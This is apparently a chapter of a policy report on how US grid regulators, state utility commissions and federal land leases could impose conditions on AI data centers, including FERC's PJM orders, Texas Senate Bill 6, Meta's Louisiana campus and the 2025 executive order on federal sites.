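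These services are optional, and a customer that chooses one accepts the risk of a power cut in return for a lower bill or an earlier start. FERC made no findings in December on the larger problem of whether PJM's region would have enough power plants for all the data centers that wanted to connect.

### The market monitor's complaint

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, which watches PJM's markets for abuses and design flaws, wanted PJM to deal with that problem by refusing service to some data centers. In November 2025 it asked FERC to determine that PJM has the authority to deny transmission service to large loads it cannot serve reliably. Data centers would then wait in a queue until there were enough power plants and lines for them. The monitor argued that PJM owes every customer reliable service, and that connecting too many data centers would make service worse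 for everyone else.

RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) reports that consumer advocates from Pennsylvania, Maryland, Illinois, Delaware and Ohio supported the monitor. They argued that PJM's review of new connections is little more than a rubber stamp if PJM cannot refuse any. New Jersey's utility regulator added that states cannot handle the problem alone, because a data center in one state can raise costs and weaken reliability in others.

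Most power plant owners and data center companies that responded opposed the complaint, saying the monitor had not shown that PJM was breaking any reliability standard. The environmental groups Natural Resources Defense Council and Sierra Club also objected. They agreed that data centers threatened reliability and affordability, but they thought the monitor's request was too vague and would intrude on the states' powers. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, shared the monitor's concerns but did not want PJM to ration connections. He preferred to bring new power plants online faster and encourage data centers to accept curtailment.

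FERC denied the complaint on March 23, 2026. It found that PJM would not violate any legal requirement if it lacked the power to refuse a data center. Reliability standards require PJM to work out how much generating capacity the region needs and to identify any shortfall, but not to fix it.

FERC decided only that the monitor had failed to prove the existing tariff unlawful, which anyone who complains about a tariff must do first. A grid operator that proposes its own change has to show no more than that the change is just and reasonable. PJM could therefore still ask FERC for the power to refuse large loads, though it has preferred to connect them and manage the shortage. Supporters of refusal wanted PJM to use it only when power or transmission was short, so it would not have stopped a developer with a dangerous model and an adequate power supply.

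### How FERC divides power between itself and the states

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered PJM and five other grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads. The other five serve New England, New York, California, much of the Midwest and the central plains. The orders did not cover the grid operator for most of Texas, which is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction.

In the PJM order, FERC set out which parts of connecting a data center it regulates. FERC has authority over interstate transmission. The engineering study for a new campus determines which upgrades the lines need, and the cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates. FERC concluded that it has exclusive authority over how grid operators and utilities carry out the study, because the study directly affects rates FERC regulates.

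FERC left it to the states to regulate the terms of retail sales to a large load, who may make those sales, and the siting and construction of the project. It also recognized state authority over which power plants get built.

FERC claimed less authority than Wright's proposal invited. It took charge of the study but said it did not yet need to decide whether it also controls the rest of the process for connecting a large customer. In support, it cited two Supreme Court rulings. In *New York v. FERC* (2002), the Court held that FERC's authority over transmission extends to retail customers who buy delivery separately from the power itself. In *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), the Court approved a limit under which FERC can regulate only practices that directly affect wholesale rates. Without that limit, FERC could claim authority over anything that affects the price of power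 indirectly, including steel prices and demand for chatbots.

Some critics wanted FERC to use its authority more fully. Smaller utilities that buy transmission from larger ones feared paying for lines built for a data center that never arrives. FERC responded preliminarily that the utility taking service for a large load should guarantee a minimum payment toward the cost, backed by financial security. Consumer advocates from five states said FERC had still not addressed how to divide the cost of transmission upgrades among customers, as Howland reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

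The guarantee would bind the utility or other company that takes transmission service, so it too would affect the AI developer only indirectly. FERC declined to require a separate agreement with the data center.

FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site that needs at least 50 MW and connects at more than 69 kV. This definition would cover steel mills as well as AI training campuses. FERC also suggested that studies take no more than 60 to 90 days, and that applicants disclose any similar requests for the same project, because developers often apply in several places and build in only one.

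These findings were preliminary, and the grid operators had 60 days to respond. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if they failed to act, but called this "a statement of duty", not a threat (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

### How PJM could cut a campus's power

On the same day, FERC set detailed terms for the three new services it had created in December and opened those services to customers that generate their own power behind the meter. Much of FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), which is more than 250 pages long, covers what happens when a customer takes more power than it should.

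Every customer on the new services must have equipment that keeps its grid use within the agreed limit. In the example above, sensors would detect that the 800 MW plant had failed, and automatic switches would disconnect enough of the campus to bring its grid use down to 200 MW. The customer pays for the design studies, and both PJM and the local transmission owner must approve the equipment. If the customer uses a special protection scheme (an automatic system that responds to a particular event in a preset way), the scheme must have a complete backup, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

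PJM also wants telemetry, a continuous feed of measurements from the site that shows how many megawatts the campus is using and how quickly that changes. FERC agreed that PJM needs to monitor these customers, but it declined to approve PJM's first proposal because PJM had not worked out the details, and told it to come back with specific requirements. Telemetry of this kind might reveal that a large job had started or stopped, but not which model was in training or what the model could do.

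The penalties depend on what went wrong:

- If a customer uses more transmission than it has reserved, it pays a financial penalty at twice the normal rate for firm contract demand.
- If it ignores an order to reduce its use, PJM terminates its service agreement after the second failure.
- If its control equipment malfunctions, PJM can suspend service for up to 120 days while engineers investigate. A second malfunction ends the agreement.

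PJM had argued that financial penalties alone would not work, because many of these customers could pay them and keep running. A rough calculation supports this. The basic hourly penalty is the customer's largest excess during the hour, multiplied by the hourly rate and by the number of five-minute intervals in which it went over its limit. Suppose firm contract demand costs $87,600 per megawatt a year, or $10 an hour, which FERC's rule doubles to a penalty rate of $20. A campus that exceeds its limit by 100 MW for a full hour, or twelve intervals, would owe $24,000. If its computing equipment cost $30 million per megawatt and lasts five years, leaving 100 MW of it idle for an hour would waste about $68,000, so the developer would save money by breaking the rule.

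A second hour of violation on the same day triggers an additional daily charge, and violations in several weeks of a month or several months of a year trigger further charges. For the same 100 MW, the annual charge would be about $17.5 million. That could deter a developer from habitual overuse, but perhaps not from overuse to finish an urgent training run.

PJM originally wanted to disqualify any customer from the new services that failed once to obey a curtailment order. Power companies and co-location developers called this excessive. Constellation, which owns many nuclear plants, pointed out that the penalty would apply regardless of fault, and other developers warned that it could strand large investments. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, replied that strict penalties were proportionate to the danger to the grid. FERC agreed with PJM about the danger but thought disqualifying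 a customer after one failure was "unnecessarily strict" and allowed two.

The developers also argued that PJM did not need such severe penalties because a transmission owner can always disconnect a site by hand. PJM answered that suddenly cutting a large load without coordination can cause failures that spread across the grid. A sudden loss of 1 GW of demand raises the grid's frequency and voltage, which operators have to correct within seconds. This risk would matter for any plan to stop a dangerous training run by cutting its power.

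If a campus loses one of the new services, its utility can still take ordinary network service for it once any necessary upgrades are complete, though the upgrades may take years. The utility can also keep using the new services for its other customers. PJM has proposed to start offering the services in June 2029, and FERC urged it to consider an earlier date.

### Remote disconnection in the central states

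The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has a more direct form of control under rules that FERC accepted in January 2026. Large loads must send SPP real-time data and give the transmission operator a way to disconnect them remotely. The transmission owner must also install monitoring equipment that can capture very fast changes in demand, and the transmission customer must pay for it. These requirements apply to ordinary grid customers of 50 MW or more, whether or not they have a power plant next door, and to some smaller ones on lower-voltage lines.

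SPP also limits how fast a large load can change its demand, normally to 20 MW per minute. At that rate, a 1,000 MW campus would need 50 minutes to shut down. Operators can direct it to change its demand faster in an emergency.

In its June order to PJM, FERC raised the concern that PJM's tariff had no similar provisions for large loads that are not co-located. It asked PJM to explain why it should not be able to disconnect these loads remotely, with the customer paying for the equipment, and to specify when it could do so. FERC gave the example of an emergency that might otherwise damage transmission equipment.

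With such equipment, a grid operator could physically stop most of the computing on a campus that depends on the grid, but the tariff limits the reasons for doing so. A PJM employee who disconnected a campus because of a worrying news report about its AI model would violate the tariff even if the report were true, and the customer could complain to FERC.

### FERC rejects PJM's plan for shortages

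In January 2026 the governors of all 13 PJM states met with White House officials and called on PJM to buy more generating capacity in a special auction. They wanted utilities with new data centers to pay for it, except where the data centers had arranged their own new capacity or agreed to be curtailed. PJM's board announced a similar approach the same day. Large loads could bring their own new generation, and some of those that did not would face power cuts before other customers, an arrangement PJM called "connect and manage."

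In September, FERC only partly approved PJM's auction because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the process (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, 2026). On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting and curtailing large loads. It said that curtailing loads that lacked matching new generation would intrude on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). Two small pieces of the plan survived (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). The decision largely left it to the states to decide whether to cut power to data centers in a shortage.

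In June, by contrast, FERC approved equipment and penalties designed to enforce power cuts. The difference probably lies in the reason for the cuts. Customers on the new transmission services choose limited use of the power lines, which FERC regulates, and must keep to that limit. PJM's October plan would have singled out customers because nobody had built enough power plants for them, and FERC regards decisions about power plants as the states' responsibility.

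PJM's plan was obviously related to grid reliability, which is PJM's central task, and the region's governors had asked for something much like it. The plan still failed, in large part because FERC thought the decision belonged to a different level of government. A plan to cut off data centers over the safety of their AI models would face the same objection and would lack the connection to reliability.

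In June, FERC offered to consider extensions of up to 90 days past the August deadline, and grid operators filed a new round of proposals in November. PJM proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). That is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had suggested for large loads. Other grid operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs.

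### Could PJM use these powers for AI safety?

PJM has no authority of its own to regulate AI. It can enforce only the tariff FERC has approved, and FERC can approve only terms the Federal Power Act allows. A requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities does not directly affect the price or delivery of power, and under *NAACP v. FPC*, FERC cannot justify the requirement by appealing to the public interest in general.

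Every term described above is also tied to events on the grid, such as a failed power plant or an overloaded line, rather than to what a data center is used for. FERC justified treating large loads as a separate group by their size and electrical behavior. Two 500 MW campuses with the same electrical equipment are the same by that standard, even if one trains frontier models and the other stores photographs. Treating them differently would invite a complaint of undue discrimination.

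One federal power could apply to some AI risks. In 2015 Congress amended the Federal Power Act to cover "grid security emergencies", which include an imminent malicious electronic attack on critical parts of the grid. Once the President identifies such an emergency in writing, the Energy Secretary can order emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time. If someone were using AI systems at a data center to attack substations, the Secretary could plausibly order PJM to disconnect the site. But this power is for attacks on the grid that are under way or about to happen, so it would not support routine safety tests before a training run, or an order to stop a model that threatened something else.

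PJM and FERC lack expertise in AI, and in these proceedings they treat it mostly as a reason to connect data centers faster. In the news release on its December order, FERC presented the new rules as contributing to national and economic security "in the AI revolution". In June it cited the White House's AI Action Plan on the need to build data centers quickly. FERC would therefore be unlikely to volunteer to slow AI down, even if it had the authority.

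A developer that disliked PJM's terms could choose ordinary network service, as Amazon in effect did at Susquehanna, or build a campus with no grid connection. Moving to another region would help less than it once did, because FERC is pushing six grid operators toward similar rules. But Texas is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction, and much of the Southeast and the West has no regional grid operator that FERC could order to adopt them.

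A grid operator does best at enforcement after construction. A county board has little influence over a data center campus once it is built, but PJM deals with its customers continuously. It can measure their electricity use and cut them off if they repeatedly break the rules. Customers with firm contract demand service must also give 42 months' notice before leaving that service.

Cutting the grid supply would still be an unreliable way to stop a training run. Backup generators could keep part of a campus going, and a campus co-located with a power plant might continue to draw on it. Developers also save copies of a model regularly during training, so they might lose a few hours of work and could then resume from the last copy at another site.

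Congress could supply the missing authority by letting an AI safety agency order a campus to stop training and requiring grid operators to carry out the order. In SPP's region, much of the equipment needed to do so would already be in place. The law would also have to cover on-site generators, leave time for a controlled reduction in demand, and say who pays if the order is mistaken. Old Dominion Electric Cooperative, a power supplier in PJM's region, has already asked FERC to consider protecting local utilities from having to pay damages if they must disconnect a co-located customer for ordinary grid reasons.

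## State utility commissions: Meta's Louisiana campus and the Texas large-load law

FERC leaves retail electric service to the states, so a state utility commission usually has more say than any federal body over the terms on which a campus buys power. Louisiana's commission used this authority in 2025 to review power plants for a single Meta campus. In Texas, the legislature passed a law covering all very large new customers on the state's main grid, and the state commission has since been writing rules under it. Both states set detailed conditions, none of which concerned AI safety.

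### How the Louisiana case worked

On October 30, 2024, the utility Entergy Louisiana asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission to approve three gas-fired power plants totaling 2,262 MW and a 60-mile transmission line. They would serve Hyperion, a data center campus that Meta planned in Richland Parish, in the state's poor and rural northeast. Entergy needed the commission's permission to build the plants and charge customers for them, though Meta did not need it to build the data center.

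A request like this starts a contested case, which runs much like a lawsuit. Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) gives the history of this case.

| Step | What happens | The Entergy case |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The utility files its plan with supporting testimony | October 30, 2024 |
| Intervention | Groups with a stake in the outcome become parties | Ten groups joined |
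| Discovery | Parties demand documents and written answers | More than 1,400 requests |
| Written testimony | Each side's experts file evidence and answer the others | April and May 2025 |
| Hearing | Lawyers cross-examine witnesses before a judge who works for the commission | July 15 to 17, 2025 |
| Recommendation | The judge proposes a decision | Skipped |
| Vote | The commissioners decide | August 20, 2025 |

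The ten groups included environmental and consumer advocates, Walmart, and industrial companies with large power bills. The commission's staff also took part, submitting its own testimony and using an outside consultant and law firm. Two of the groups, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked for the application to be dismissed.

Entergy settled with the staff on July 2, before the hearing began. Walmart, the Sierra Club and the Southern Renewable Energy Association signed an expanded version on July 11. The signatories then asked the commissioners to decide on the settlement without waiting for the judge's recommendation.

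Davante Lewis, one of the five elected commissioners, asked Entergy why it wanted to skip the judge's recommendation. Larry Hand, speaking for Entergy, replied that the company would have asked for the settlement whatever the judge recommended, and that the recommendation might have left out protections the parties had negotiated, according to the meeting transcript (Louisiana Public Service Commission, 2025). Entergy had also avoided the usual competitive bidding for new plants, which Hand said would have added a year. Energy Connects' *Entergy to Build Three Gas Plants for Meta's Biggest Data Center* cites a Citigroup report that the commission sped up its decision after Entergy argued that delay could send Meta to another state.

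The commissioners approved the settlement four to one (Tomich, 2025, *Louisiana bets big on Meta, approving major gas power expansion*). Lewis voted against it.

### What the settlement requires

The settlement mainly addresses the risk that Entergy's other customers will have to pay for Meta's power plants. Meta had signed a 15-year contract with a minimum monthly bill, which it owes even if it uses little power. Lane Sisung, the staff's consultant, told the commissioners that these minimum bills would cover the full cost of the three plants over the 15 years, including any overruns. Meta's parent company guaranteed its subsidiary's obligations. Hand estimated that the project would raise or lower an ordinary customer's monthly bill by about a dollar.

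Other customers still face some risk, because a utility recovers the cost of a gas plant over about 30 years. Hand said the plants would be half paid for when Meta's contract ends. If Meta did not renew, other customers would have to pay the rest, which would be about $1.6 billion if the plants cost $3.2 billion and Entergy recovers that evenly. Hand argued that Entergy would need the plants by then anyway to replace older plants.

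Meta would also owe a termination fee if it left early, but the fee is based on the plants' expected cost, so it would not rise if construction went over budget. The staff objected to this in its testimony. Sisung told the commissioners that Entergy had tried and failed to get a better term from Meta, and that the staff had decided the other protections were enough. Meta did not have to give way on this term, even though protecting customers from such costs is central to the commission's job.

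Entergy also accepted continuing duties:

- It sends the staff quarterly updates on construction costs and schedules.
- It reports Meta's electricity use, demand and bills to the staff every year. No other party may see these reports.
- It tells the commission within 30 days if it materially changes or cancels its contract with Meta.
- It monitors the quality of power at the substation that serves the campus.
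- It had 90 days to file a study of what would happen to the grid if the campus's computing load suddenly disappeared.

The commission expressly did not approve the contract between Entergy and Meta. Dana Shelton, the staff's outside lawyer, said it was better for the commission to "keep its powder dry". If Entergy manages the contract badly, the commission can refuse to let it recover the resulting costs from customers. That penalty would fall on Entergy's shareholders, so it would be a poor way to enforce a promise by Meta about AI safety.

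In October 2025 Meta moved the campus into a joint venture that is 80% owned by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Meta leases the buildings back for an initial four years, with options to extend. It could leave the buildings long before its 15-year power contract ends, which makes the parent company's guarantee more important to Entergy's other customers.

### Did anyone ask what the campus would compute?

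The commissioners who questioned Hand asked about bidding, turbine prices, solar power, carbon capture, Meta's finances and the size of the load, but none asked what Meta would train at Hyperion. Hand said Entergy had planned for a computing load of up to 2.2 GW but added, "We don't know exactly how, when they're going to use it." To plan its power plants, Entergy needed to know the campus's maximum demand but nothing about Meta's models.

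The settlement's terms on power quality are the ones most closely tied to the computing itself. During a large training run, thousands of chips work simultaneously and then pause together to exchange results, so the campus's demand can swing sharply within seconds. Swings at certain frequencies can twist and damage the shafts of nearby generators. The settlement requires Entergy to investigate if its monitors detect signs of this "torsional stress", which an engineer can study from electrical measurements alone.

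The commission could probably have compelled answers to questions about computing if they were relevant to the grid, such as how much of the campus would be used for training. Meta was not a party to the case, so the 1,400 requests went to Entergy, which could hand over only what it had. But state commissions can generally subpoena relevant evidence from non-parties. The commission could also have withheld approval of the plants until Entergy got the information from Meta.

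If a party had asked whether Meta's models could help someone build a weapon, Entergy could have objected that the answer was irrelevant to whether the state needed three gas plants. The answer might also have been outdated by the time the campus opened.

The public might never have seen the answer either. Entergy filed part of the settlement papers under seal as competitively sensitive. The staff could read them, as could parties that had signed confidentiality agreements. Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Louisiana Regulators Rush Approval of Entergy, Meta Gas-Powered Data Center Plan* (2025) criticizes the agreement between Entergy and Meta as opaque. However, sealed filings would suit a confidential report on a dangerous-capability test.

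No AI safety organization was a party. One could have asked to intervene, but it would have had to show a stake in a case about power plants. If admitted, it could have filed expert testimony on the risks of frontier models and cross-examined Entergy's witnesses. Commissioners are supposed to decide on the evidence in the record, so without such a party they would have had little basis for imposing a safety condition.

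### How far does the "public interest" go?

The Louisiana commissioners took a broad view of the public interest when explaining their support for the project. Foster Campbell, whose district includes the site, said that northeast Louisiana needed "some social engineering" and compared the campus to the Superdome, the New Orleans stadium he had voted to fund as a state senator. Hand told the commissioners that jobs, taxes and economic stimulus were part of the public interest they had to balance.

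If a commission can count jobs in a project's favor, perhaps it can also count the dangers of AI against it, and *NAACP v. FPC* would not bind a Louisiana court that agreed. But a commission would need much clearer authority to order Meta to test its models, because that is a different kind of decision from voting on a power plant, even when the vote takes jobs into account.

The commissioners described their protective role more narrowly. In his motion, Campbell praised the settlement for reducing the risk to other electric customers. Eric Skrmetta, the vice chairman, said the commission had to view new plants as a burden on the public and praised the deal for lifting that burden.

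Some of the deal went beyond that role. Meta volunteered up to $1 million a year to help elderly and disabled people pay their power bills, and at the meeting Hand committed Entergy to contribute the same amount. Meta could also have volunteered a promise about AI safety, but nobody negotiating the deal had a reason to ask for one.

### Rules for every large customer: AEP Ohio's tariff

Louisiana negotiated terms for one campus, whereas a large-load tariff sets them in advance for every customer above a certain size. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved such a tariff for new data centers above 25 MW served by AEP Ohio, the utility for much of central Ohio. These customers must pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up period. They must also prove they can afford the commitment and pay an exit fee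 if they cancel.

For example, a campus that signs up for 1,000 MW but uses only 500 MW still pays for 850 MW. Data centers had asked AEP Ohio for about 30 GW before the tariff, and requests fell to about 13 GW afterward. Many of the earlier requests were probably speculative.

AEP Ohio's tariff singles out data centers, which shows that a commission can sometimes treat customers differently based on their business. But the commission still had to justify the difference under utility law. Data centers had asked for far more power than AEP Ohio could deliver, and other customers might have had to pay for lines that the data centers never used.

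### What Texas Senate Bill 6 requires

Texas had a similar problem on a larger scale. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had a peak demand of 86 GW in 2024 and expected another 130 to 150 GW by 2030, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). In June 2025 the state enacted Senate Bill 6, which required the Public Utility Commission of Texas to write standards for connecting very large customers. According to the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, the standards are meant to support business development, limit the cost of infrastructure that goes unused, and keep the grid reliable.

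The standards apply to new or expanded connections above 75 MW at a single site, and the commission can lower that threshold but not raise it. A customer above it has to:

- tell its utility whether it is pursuing a similar project elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change or drop this one;
- show that it owns, leases or otherwise controls the site;
- report any backup generators that can supply at least half of its demand but cannot send power to the grid;
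- pay at least $100,000 for an initial study of its effect on the grid; and
- provide financial security, or another commitment the commission accepts, toward the cost of new transmission lines.

None of these disclosures covers what the computers will be used for, so the developer of a frontier training campus and the owner of a cryptocurrency mine could fill in the same form. ERCOT can see the information it needs for planning, but the law keeps competitively sensitive details out of public records.

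The commission had some choice over how strict to be. Its March 2026 draft included a nonrefundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW campus. The final version of September 18 dropped that fee and kept a flat $100,000 charge for the study, according to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026). A project can also fall up to 24 months behind schedule before its utility must report the unused capacity to ERCOT.

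### Cutting power in an emergency

Senate Bill 6 gives ERCOT two ways to reduce large customers' demand when power is short. The first applies to customers with the backup generators described above. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the market services available to it, it can have the utility order these customers to run their generators or cut their power use.

If that is not enough, ERCOT orders utilities to cut off customers, as it did during the winter storm of February 2021. Utilities must have a plan for curtailing any customer that connects to high-voltage lines after 2025, and install the necessary equipment before the customer connects. The law exempts certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities. The curtailment provision can be used only during a power shortage, although news reports have called it a "kill switch".

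A campus with enough backup generators for its full load could comply with an order to run them or cut its use of grid power without interrupting a training run. The generators would still have to meet air pollution rules, which the law expressly leaves in force.

The commission has more discretion over a campus that would connect beside an existing power plant. ERCOT has 120 days to study the effect on the grid, and the commission then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or set reasonable conditions. If the commission misses the deadline, the arrangement counts as approved. In July 2026 the commission approved an AI data center beside a wind farm and required it to cut its power use quickly in grid emergencies, according to *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026).

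The law allows only conditions that are necessary for reliability, so the commission could not have required a model evaluation. It also lets only the commission, ERCOT, the local utility and the companies making the arrangement take part in these cases. An AI safety group could have asked to join the Louisiana case, but it would have no right to take part in a Texas co-location case.

### What a legislature can add

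A state utility commission normally regulates utilities directly and their customers indirectly, through the terms of utility service. Senate Bill 6 removed much of the doubt about whether Texas could impose requirements directly on large customers. Customers have challenged the Texas commission's authority where it has gone beyond the law's express terms, as they did over the July 2026 rule on voltage disturbances.

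E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that Floyd Walker, a member of the commission's staff, defended that rule in a memo by distinguishing between regulating data center infrastructure and regulating data centers. He compared the rule to wiring standards, which affect homeowners without regulating them. By that reasoning, the commission's mandate is narrow. It can set rules for the electrical equipment that connects a campus to the grid, but a rule about the models the campus trains would regulate the data center's business, which Walker said the commission was not doing.

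The legislature could pass a short amendment giving the commission the authority it lacks to play a role in AI safety. For example, the amendment could require any customer above 75 MW that trains frontier models to give its utility a certificate from a state AI office before receiving power. AI experts at the office would decide which evaluations the developer had to run and whether the results were good enough. The utility would only check that the certificate was valid, much as it checks that a customer controls its site.

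In the same 2025 session as Senate Bill 6, the Texas legislature passed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which bans some intentional misuses of AI, such as building a system to encourage people to harm themselves. The attorney general enforces the act, and compliance is not a condition of grid service.

In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit under which data center projects could lose access to the grid if they do not disclose information about their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community, according to *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026). Senate Bill 6 does not require information on water use or community effects. The audit therefore suggests that a governor can add questions unrelated to electricity, at least while developers would rather answer than sue. A question about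 AI safety plans would be easy to add, but denying power because of the answer would be much harder to defend in court.

### Expertise, enforcement and the risk that developers leave

Neither state's commission could impose an AI safety condition under its present law. Even with a new law, a commission would need people who could judge the evidence. Louisiana's staff hired a consultant and a law firm for the Meta case, and together they produced more than 140 pages of testimony. A commission could hire AI evaluators in the same way. But the Louisiana case took almost 300 days to reach a vote, and a developer may release several new models in that time. A commission that had to approve each model would either greatly delay the developer or rely on outdated results.

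Both states can keep monitoring a campus after it opens. Louisiana will receive reports on Meta's electricity use throughout the contract. Texas can cut a customer's power during a shortage, and it must review any open-ended condition on a co-located campus at least every five years. A safety law could use the same reporting duties and equipment, but it would need its own penalties because Louisiana's fall on Entergy and Texas can cut power only during a shortage.

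Louisiana also had to compete for the campus. Hand told the commissioners that Meta had been looking at sites elsewhere in the South and considered Louisiana only after Entergy approached it. Demanding a safety condition at that point could have ended the discussion.

Texas is in a stronger position because so many developers want to build there. ERCOT had an estimated 474 GW of connection requests in August 2026 (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Many of those projects will never be built, but the state could lose a large number and still have more than its grid could serve. But the commission dropped the $50,000 fee in September, while the governor's pause on new connections was in force. If Texas was unwilling to charge developers that fee to protect its own grid, it would probably be reluctant to risk losing them over AI safety.

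## AI safety terms in federal land leases: the January 2025 order and the leases that followed

The federal government owns land that AI developers want, so it can bargain with them as a landlord as well as regulate them. On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed an executive order to lease federal sites for AI data centers. Developers would have had to protect their model weights and cooperate with government evaluations of their models, requirements that went well beyond anything FERC, Louisiana or Texas has imposed. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before any agency had signed a lease under it. The Energy Department has since offered land on terms that mostly don't cover the models.

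### What the January 2025 order required

Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three sites each, if possible, for "frontier AI data centers". The term meant a data center that could develop, within a reasonable time, a model roughly matching the state of the art in performance or in the computing used to make it. The definition singled out frontier training, whereas utility tariffs usually classify customers by megawatts.

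The two departments were to open a competition by March 31, 2025 and announce winners by June 30. Construction was to start by January 2026, and the data centers were to run at full capacity by the end of 2027. Each applicant would submit a plan for the frontier training it proposed to do at the site and a security plan, including rules on who and what could enter. In Louisiana, by contrast, the commissioners approved three power plants without asking what Meta would train.

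Section 4(h) of the order listed ten groups of lease terms. Four of them dealt with the AI work or the people behind it:

- Security: tenants would follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. The standards would protect model weights as well as buildings and equipment.
- Evaluation: tenants would sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested AI models. It would provide for joint research and evaluations to assess "national-security or other significant risks".
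- Investors: tenants would report who was financing the data center and the models, and would limit the role of anyone the Defense or Energy Secretary objected to on national security grounds.
- National security: tenants would take part in recurring assessments of what their models meant for national security. Where appropriate, they would also offer the models to the government on terms at least as good as market rates.

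The other terms had more to do with energy and industrial policy. Tenants had to obtain enough new clean power to match their electricity use hour by hour, pay fair market value for the land, and either buy an appropriate share of American-made chips or plan to qualify such chips for later use. They also had to plan how to offer spare computing capacity to startups. For most developers, the clean power would probably have cost far more than the evaluations.

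### How strong the terms were

The security term was the firmest of the four because it required tenants to meet standards that the government would choose. The evaluation term was much looser, with no timing for evaluations, no definition of a bad result and no consequence for one. The order contained no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a training run.

Suppose a tenant trains a model on a federal site, and the AI Safety Institute finds that the model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The tenant has met its obligation by cooperating with the test. The government now knows about the danger, but it can stop the tenant from releasing the model only if another lease term or another law allows it.

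OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed voluntary testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, so for them the order would mainly have made such testing a condition of keeping the land. It would have changed more for a developer without such an agreement.

The evaluation term covered models that a tenant developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site. A tenant could not have avoided it by training a model elsewhere and then running it on the leased land. But the term would not have covered a model that the tenant kept entirely off the site.

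The order also left a gap in who had to comply. It placed most duties on "non-Federal parties", which it defined as companies that signed a contract with one of the two departments. A real estate company could have signed the lease, built the data center and rented it to an AI developer that had no contract with the government. To bind that developer, the departments would have had to require the real estate company to pass the terms on to its tenants.

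The order also told the Secretaries to include these terms only as far as their existing legal authority allowed, and only if the terms did not harm national defense, national security or the public interest. A president can tell agencies how to use the powers Congress gave them but cannot give them new ones. A Secretary could have left out the term requiring model evaluations if the department's lawyers doubted that it had the authority to demand them.

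### Why a landlord can ask for more than a regulator

As a landlord, the federal government can usually turn an applicant away, because nobody has a right to lease federal land, whereas a regulator generally has to approve an applicant who meets the legal requirements. The government as landlord also has no duty to serve, unlike a utility. The Constitution lets Congress make rules for federal property, and in *Camfield v. United States* (1897) the Supreme Court compared the government's rights over its land to those of an ordinary owner.

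The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which invited companies to build data centers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, illustrates how much control a federal landlord expects. The department could reject every proposal at its sole discretion, refuse consent to a sublease for any justifiable reason, and enter the property at reasonable times, or at any time in an emergency. The tenant could use the land only in ways the lease expressly permitted. A state utility commission could not write most of these terms into a tariff.

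Congress gave the departments this freedom. Under 42 U.S.C. 7256, the Energy Secretary may lease certain land on terms the Secretary "considers appropriate to promote national security or the public interest". Under 10 U.S.C. 2667, the Defense Department may lease land on terms it thinks will promote the national defense or serve the public interest. Biden's order repeatedly used nearly the same words, presumably so that these statutes would authorize each lease term.

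*NAACP v. FPC* is a weaker obstacle to AI safety terms in land leases than to similar conditions set by a power regulator. A court could still read "public interest" in light of the leasing statutes' purposes, but both statutes also explicitly mention security or defense. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons complex, so it could easily justify testing whether a model helps someone design a nuclear weapon. It would find it harder to justify a lease term that requires testing for biased hiring advice.

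The department also knows more about some AI risks than the regulators discussed so far. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test whether Anthropic's models reveal dangerous nuclear information. Under Biden's order, the AI Safety Institute would have supplied further expertise, so the department would not have needed to judge every model itself.

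### Where that freedom ends

Congress limits which land the departments may lease and for how long. Under 42 U.S.C. 7256, the Energy Department can lease only property that it does not currently need at a facility it is closing or reconfiguring. The first term of such a lease generally cannot exceed ten years, though the Secretary can agree to longer renewals. A Defense Department lease cannot exceed five years unless the Secretary finds that a longer one would serve national defense or the public interest, and the tenant must pay at least fair market value. The Energy Department cited a different law, the Atomic Energy Act, as its authority at Oak Ridge.

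Courts may also object if the government uses its contracts to regulate a whole industry. In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies to stop doing business with large contractors that permanently replaced striking workers. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), a federal appeals court struck down the order because federal labor law let employers hire permanent replacements, and the order amounted to changing that rule across much of the economy. No federal statute gives AI developers a comparable right to train models untested. Even so, a lease term about models on the leased site would be easier to defend in court than one about the tenant's work elsewhere.

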